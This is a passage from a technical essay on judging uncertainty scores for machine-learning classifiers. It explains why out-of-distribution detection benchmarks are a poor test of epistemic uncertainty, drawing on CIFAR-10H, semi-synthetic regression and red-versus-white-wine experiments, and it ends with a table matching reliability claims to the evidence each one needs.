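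The ambiguity score also depends on which meanings of a word the language model has learned. If the model hasn't learned one of them, it won't write a clarification for that meaning, and an ambiguous question will look clear. The method also clarifies different phrases independently, so it can combine meanings that don't fit together. In the paper's example, a man in a suit may be a robber or a customer, and the bank he walks into may be a financial institution or a riverside. The combination of robber and riverside is implausible, but it still adds to the measured ambiguity.

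## What a good score does and does not show about reliability

A good result on clean digits, ambiguous digits and clothing shows that the scores separate these three groups. Concluding that the scores measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty means treating an image's group as if it measured the classifier's uncertainty about that image. Concluding that the scores will also show when the classifier may be wrong means assuming that mistakes come only from ambiguity or unfamiliarity, and that the inputs in use resemble those in the test.

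### Groups as a stand-in for uncertainty

Mucsányi and colleagues and *probly* use OOD detection to judge epistemic uncertainty, because this uncertainty should be highest for images from a source that was not in the classifier's training data. But *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best possible OOD detector and a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty are different scores.

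Epistemic uncertainty can be defined as regret, the extra loss a classifier incurs because it doesn't know the true class probabilities. With log loss, regret is the divergence of the predicted probabilities from the true ones. It is therefore zero for a digit that people label "4" half the time and "9" the other half, if the classifier gives each a probability of 0.5. Kotelevskii and Panov derive mutual information as an estimate of this regret.

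The best score for telling two sources of images apart is the likelihood ratio p_ood(x) / p_id(x), which is how much more often image x occurs in the OOD source than in the training source. This ratio doesn't depend on the labels or the classifier's predictions. It also changes with the OOD source, so the best score for detecting clothing differs from the best score for detecting letters.

Feature density estimates only the denominator of this fraction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with points on a line. The in-distribution points follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and the OOD points one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the in-distribution points gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is about seven times as common among the OOD points and −2 is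 about 400 times as common among the in-distribution points. The model's AUROC is 0.855, while treating larger numbers as more likely to be OOD gives 0.921.

Li and colleagues found the same conflict in the features of an ImageNet classifier. They fitted Gaussians to each class, much as DDU does, and OOD detection improved steadily as they deliberately made the fit worse. A high AUROC for feature density therefore doesn't imply that the density is accurate, or vice versa.

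#### Whether more data removes the signal

Li and colleagues also argue that correct epistemic uncertainty can fail to detect OOD inputs. With enough in-distribution data, a model becomes certain of its parameters, so its epistemic uncertainty, measured by mutual information, falls to zero even though OOD inputs still exist. They demonstrated this by training a network with a Bayesian last layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, OOD detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network.

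This argument is too general. A single linear layer has relatively few parameters, and the training images can determine all of them. A larger network may remain uncertain about shoes however many digits it is trained on, as in Young's example with the hidden bit. But the correct epistemic uncertainty for a shoe then depends on the model's assumptions about how digits and shoes are related, not just on the shoe coming from another dataset.

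Feature collapse can also make a new class hard to detect. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs overlapped so much with those of cats that Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Larger networks learn more features that distinguish new classes, but a linear classifier trained on the largest model's features, using both ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD images, still had an AUROC more than five points below perfect. The researchers call this shortfall irreducible, although a more flexible detector might find differences that a linear one misses.

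#### Whether the two tests favour the same methods

Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10H, treating the human votes as the true class probabilities. They discarded the photographs with the highest epistemic scores, a few at a time, and measured the average regret on the rest. With a good epistemic score, regret should fall quickly. The table shows the rank correlation between the methods' ranking on this test and their ranking on OOD detection.

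| Images | Similar OOD images | Less similar OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Faces labelled with apparent age | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The median correlation was 0.21 on five of the DCIC datasets, where the OOD images came from the other datasets in the collection. Random variation in training doesn't explain the disagreement on CIFAR-10H, because the regret rankings from two random starts correlated at 0.93.

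If we treat the 14 methods as a sample of possible methods, the sample is so small that a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.65. The correlation also depends on the choice of loss. When the researchers measured regret with the Brier score or the error rate instead of log loss, the correlations on CIFAR-10H were between 0.22 and 0.53.

The two tests also use different images. Regret requires true class probabilities, so the researchers measured it on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and could not have measured it on OOD images such as house numbers. The results are good evidence that OOD detection is a poor guide to how well a method estimates epistemic uncertainty on familiar images. They don't show whether the method's uncertainty scores on OOD images are too high or too low.

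### When detection is the goal

OOD detection benchmarks are still useful for testing OOD detection itself. A hospital that wants an alarm when someone uploads a holiday photograph instead of an ultrasound image needs a score that separates the two. The score can be mutual information, feature density or a check of the file's colours, as long as it works on the uploads the hospital receives.

Recent papers differ in how they apply this distinction. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) excludes OOD detection from its evaluation of epistemic uncertainty because its score measures the effect of vague labels, not whether an image comes from the training source. It reports OOD results separately for readers who want a detector. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) keeps the usual test but adds Li and colleagues' objection as a caveat. *Uncertainty Quantification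 for Machine Learning* (2025) found that mutual information detected OOD images better than two related measures for models trained on CIFAR-10, but warns that the result may depend on the type of OOD data. All three approaches are reasonable, but a high AUROC in any of them supports only a claim about detection.

### A direct test against known uncertainty

Researchers can test epistemic uncertainty directly if they create the data themselves, because they then know what a model could have learned from it. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) does this for regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class.

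#### Posterior risk

Many functions could have produced the same training data. The posterior risk of a prediction is its expected loss averaged over these functions, each weighted by its probability given the data.

Suppose that, for one input, the plausible functions have an average value of 10 and a variance of 4, the measurement noise has a variance of 1, and the model predicts 13. With squared error, the posterior risk is

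1 + 4 + (13 − 10)² = 14.

The aleatoric part is 1, from the noise. The epistemic part is 13, of which 4 comes from the spread of the plausible functions and 9 from the model's bias, the gap between its prediction and the average of those functions.

More common definitions of epistemic uncertainty leave out one of these contributions. The spread alone is 4, which does not reflect how far the prediction is from the average. Regret compares the prediction with the true function, so it would be zero if the true value happened to be 13. The prediction would then be right by luck, because the data gave no reason to prefer 13 to 10.

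#### The design

Wizgall and colleagues took the inputs from 13 real tables, including measurements of wine, concrete and diamonds, and discarded the recorded outcomes. They then drew a random function from a known family, used it to compute new outcomes, and added noise of a known size. This let them work out which functions remained plausible given the training data. They call these datasets semi-synthetic because only the inputs are real.

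They used three families of functions: Gaussian processes, which here often give smooth curves; sums of decision trees, which give steps; and small neural networks. They also used four patterns of noise and two patterns of training data, one of which left out the outermost fifth of the inputs. This gave 13 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 312 combinations, each generated ten times. They measured the rank correlation between estimated and known uncertainty for 17 methods.

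#### The results

The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. VLGP and SNGP-Het did best on both. VLGP models the outcome and the noise level as two separate Gaussian processes, and SNGP-Het puts a Gaussian process on top of a neural network with spectral normalisation. An evidential network was one of the two worst at estimating epistemic uncertainty. Methods did better when the function came from a family like their own, but the best and worst methods were the same for all three families.

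Every method's epistemic estimate followed the spread of the plausible functions more closely than it followed the full epistemic part of the posterior risk, so the estimates largely left out the methods' bias. Some of this is unavoidable, because a prediction known to be 3 too high would be lowered. A model could still learn where large errors are likely without learning their direction, but disagreement between ensemble members can't reveal an error they all share.

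Wizgall and colleagues also tested each of eight neural-network methods with and without spectral normalisation, a comparison missing from the original Dirty-MNIST experiment. For the four methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network, spectral normalisation raised the correlation between the estimated and known values by 0.10 to 0.11. It made no difference to ensembles and made SWAG worse. These results support the reasons for constraining the network in DDU, though the study did not test DDU and used tabular data.

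Known uncertainties also help settle whether aleatoric and epistemic estimates should be correlated. In these datasets, the correlation between the noise and the spread of the plausible functions averaged 0.42, and the correlation between an ensemble's two estimates was 0.36. Paplhám and colleagues calculated the correlation between the true aleatoric uncertainty and the regret on CIFAR-10H. It was much higher, at 0.87, because their classifiers made most of their errors on ambiguous photographs. So the correlations of 0.93 or more that Mucsányi and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 are weaker evidence of failed disentanglement than they first appeared.

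#### Red and white wine

Wizgall and colleagues then checked whether the same methods would perform best on an OOD test. They trained the methods on white wines and used the epistemic estimates to detect red wines. In a second version, they chose red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, so that distance alone could no longer separate them. The table shows the AUROC for several scores.

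| Score | All wines | Wines at equal distances |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| VLGP | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Neural-network ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| True spread of the plausible functions | 0.986 | 0.643 |
| Classifier trained on both kinds of wine | 0.997 | 0.954 |

(The researchers computed the true spread only for the Gaussian-process functions, for which the ensemble's AUROC at equal distances was 0.645.)

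On all wines, the OOD test and the direct test ranked the methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.78. At equal distances, the correlation was 0.28, or about zero with the spread alone as the target.

In this table, Mahalanobis distance detects red wine almost perfectly without using any predictions, so OOD detection doesn't require an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. At equal distances, the exact spread reaches only 0.643, while a classifier that has seen both kinds of wine reaches 0.954. Correct epistemic uncertainty can therefore miss most of the difference between two sources.

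Wizgall and colleagues conclude that OOD detection can't directly evaluate epistemic uncertainty, because the choice of OOD data determines which methods look best. Their results also show why the test is still useful. At equal distances, the true variance was 36% higher for red wines than for white ones. The ensemble's estimate was 49% higher, while VLGP's was only 5% higher. VLGP had tracked the true variance far better among white wines, so its average in the direct test didn't reveal its weakness on red ones. The comparison uses only one shift and about 134 wines of each colour per run, and they describe it as an illustration.

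#### What carries over to classifiers

For a classifier graded by log loss, posterior risk also has three parts: the average entropy of the plausible class probabilities, their mutual information, and the divergence of their average from the classifier's prediction. Suppose every plausible function gives "4" and "9" a probability of 0.5 each, but every member of an ensemble gives "4" a probability of 0.9. The ensemble's mutual information is zero because its members agree, even though the plausible average diverges from its prediction by 0.511 nats. As with a regression model, the uncertainty estimate from an ensemble of classifiers can leave out the ensemble's bias.

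The rankings are much less likely to carry over to images. The tables had 4 to 21 input columns, compared with 784 pixels in an MNIST image, and the neural networks were small. The noise in these regression tasks didn't depend on the unknown function, whereas a digit's ambiguity consists of the class probabilities that the classifier is trying to learn. Even an unusual wine has a correct outcome to predict, unlike a shoe shown to a digit classifier. The study is good evidence that OOD rankings can mislead, but weak evidence about which method to choose for images.

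### From uncertainty to mistakes

Even a score that measured both uncertainties correctly might not identify a classifier's mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears and receives a picture of an ape species missing from its training data. If it answers "ape", it is correct, but an OOD test may still require a high uncertainty score. The same test counts a low score as correct for every familiar image, including those the classifier gets wrong.

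Li and colleagues give a text example of this ambiguity, using a language model trained on the same entailment task as in AmbiEnt. When they set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs, it also accepted more than 95% of pairs from another collection, SNLI, so the score was useless as a detector. But SNLI has the same three labels, so accepting its pairs is the right decision if the model labels them correctly. The OOD test doesn't measure whether the labels are correct.

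Jaeger and colleagues compared scores by how well they helped a classifier avoid errors on corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. The highest softmax probability, the simplest score in the study, performed best overall. It can't distinguish ambiguity from unfamiliarity, so a score can be good at catching errors without separating the two.

Paplhám and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10H support the same conclusion. Total expected loss and regret gave almost the same ordering of the photographs, with a correlation of 0.99, and almost the same ranking of the methods. Since the regret ranking had little relation to the OOD ranking, a method's success at detecting OOD images did little to predict how well it could detect the classifier's ordinary errors.

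### Cases outside the three groups

Some inputs are both ambiguous and unfamiliar, such as a digit painted on a wall that could be a 4 or a 9. DDU would flag this image for its low feature density, without using the class probabilities. That is safe, but a person who then receives the image can't settle it either, and separating the uncertainties was supposed to prevent that wasted effort. Ambiguity can also lower the mutual information, even when the ensemble members' probabilities are equally far apart. If two members give "4" probabilities of 0.70 and 1.00, the mutual information is 0.117, but if they give 0.35 and 0.65, so that the digit also looks ambiguous, it is only 0.046.

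A classifier can misclassify a digit that people read easily. Suppose a network has learned that any digit with a closed loop at the top is a 9, and it receives a 4 with a closed top that every reader recognises from its straight lines. If all the members of an ensemble have learned the same rule, they all predict 9 with high confidence, so entropy and mutual information are both low. The image's features may also lie among those of ordinary 9s, in which case the feature density is high. The benchmark would count these scores as correct because the image is in the clean group.

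Wrong labels cause different problems in testing and training. If a clear 4 has the label "9" in the test set, a classifier's correct, confident answer of "4" counts as an error. In the training set, the effect depends on the pattern of errors. Random errors act like the deliberate label swaps in CIFAR, making the network uncertain about images that people find clear. If the annotators labelled every 4 with a closed top as "9", the network learns to make the same mistake and shows no uncertainty.

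The three groups also leave out adversarial digits. Mahalanobis distance detected these well in Weiss and colleagues' comparison, but the attacks were designed to change the label, not to avoid detection. An attacker who knows which score a system uses can look for a change that alters the label and also keeps the score low. Showing that a system resists attack requires testing it against attackers who try this.

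Conditions can also change gradually after deployment, such as when a scanner's lamp dims. Suppose an uncertainty score follows a normal distribution and the threshold flags 5% of images in the first month. If the average score rises by a tenth of a standard deviation each month, the same threshold flags 33% a year later, even though each month differs little from the one before. The extra flags are useful if the classifier has started to misread the digits and otherwise a nuisance. A fixed test set of digits and clothing can't show which will happen.

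A classifier can get a better OOD score while becoming less reliable. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about a set of outliers. This improved its detection of most new classes, but its accuracy on known classes under changed conditions fell by more than 10%. They point out that a classifier should often cope with such changes instead of flagging them.

### Matching claims to evidence

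*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) presents its OOD experiment as a comparison of several scores on the shifts it studied, and states that this doesn't make any of them a universally reliable detector. Other papers could limit their claims in the same way when they lack the evidence for broader ones.

Testing on several OOD sources helps most when they differ in kind. On CIFAR-10H, the method rankings for similar and less similar OOD photographs had a correlation of 0.92, so the second set added little information about which method was best. In the wine test, removing differences in distance changed the ranking much more. Li and colleagues found that the best features for detecting one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

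Repeated training runs are necessary because some methods are very unstable. In the test with all the wines, the evidential network's average AUROC over 15 runs was 0.48, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.63. Single runs must have varied even more, so a researcher who trained it once could have reported almost anything. (The runs used different generated outcomes as well as different random starts.)

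The operator also has to set the threshold in advance, and needs data from where the classifier will be used to learn how many alarms the threshold will cause and how many will be correct.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The score ranks these OOD images above these digits. | AUROC on these images, with separate results for clean and ambiguous digits, over repeated training runs |
| One score responds to ambiguity and another to unfamiliarity. | Each score tested on every pair of groups, with ambiguous inputs that nobody selected by an uncertainty score |
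| The aleatoric score measures how ambiguous an input is. | Agreement with known label probabilities, or with many independent human votes per input |
| The epistemic score measures what the model doesn't know. | Comparison with known uncertainty in generated data, or with regret on inputs that many people have labelled |
| The score detects unfamiliar inputs in general. | Several OOD sources that differ in kind, after checks for known classes and for shortcuts such as brightness |
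| This method is better than that one. | Repeated training runs of both, on several datasets that resemble the intended use |
| The system will flag unfamiliar inputs in use. | Detection and false-alarm rates at a threshold fixed in advance, on data from the place of use with a realistic share of OOD inputs |
| The system will know when it may be wrong. | Error rate among the answers it gives at that threshold, on checked labels from the place of use, including confident mistakes and changed conditions |
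| It will continue to do so. | The same measurement repeated on newly labelled inputs after deployment |
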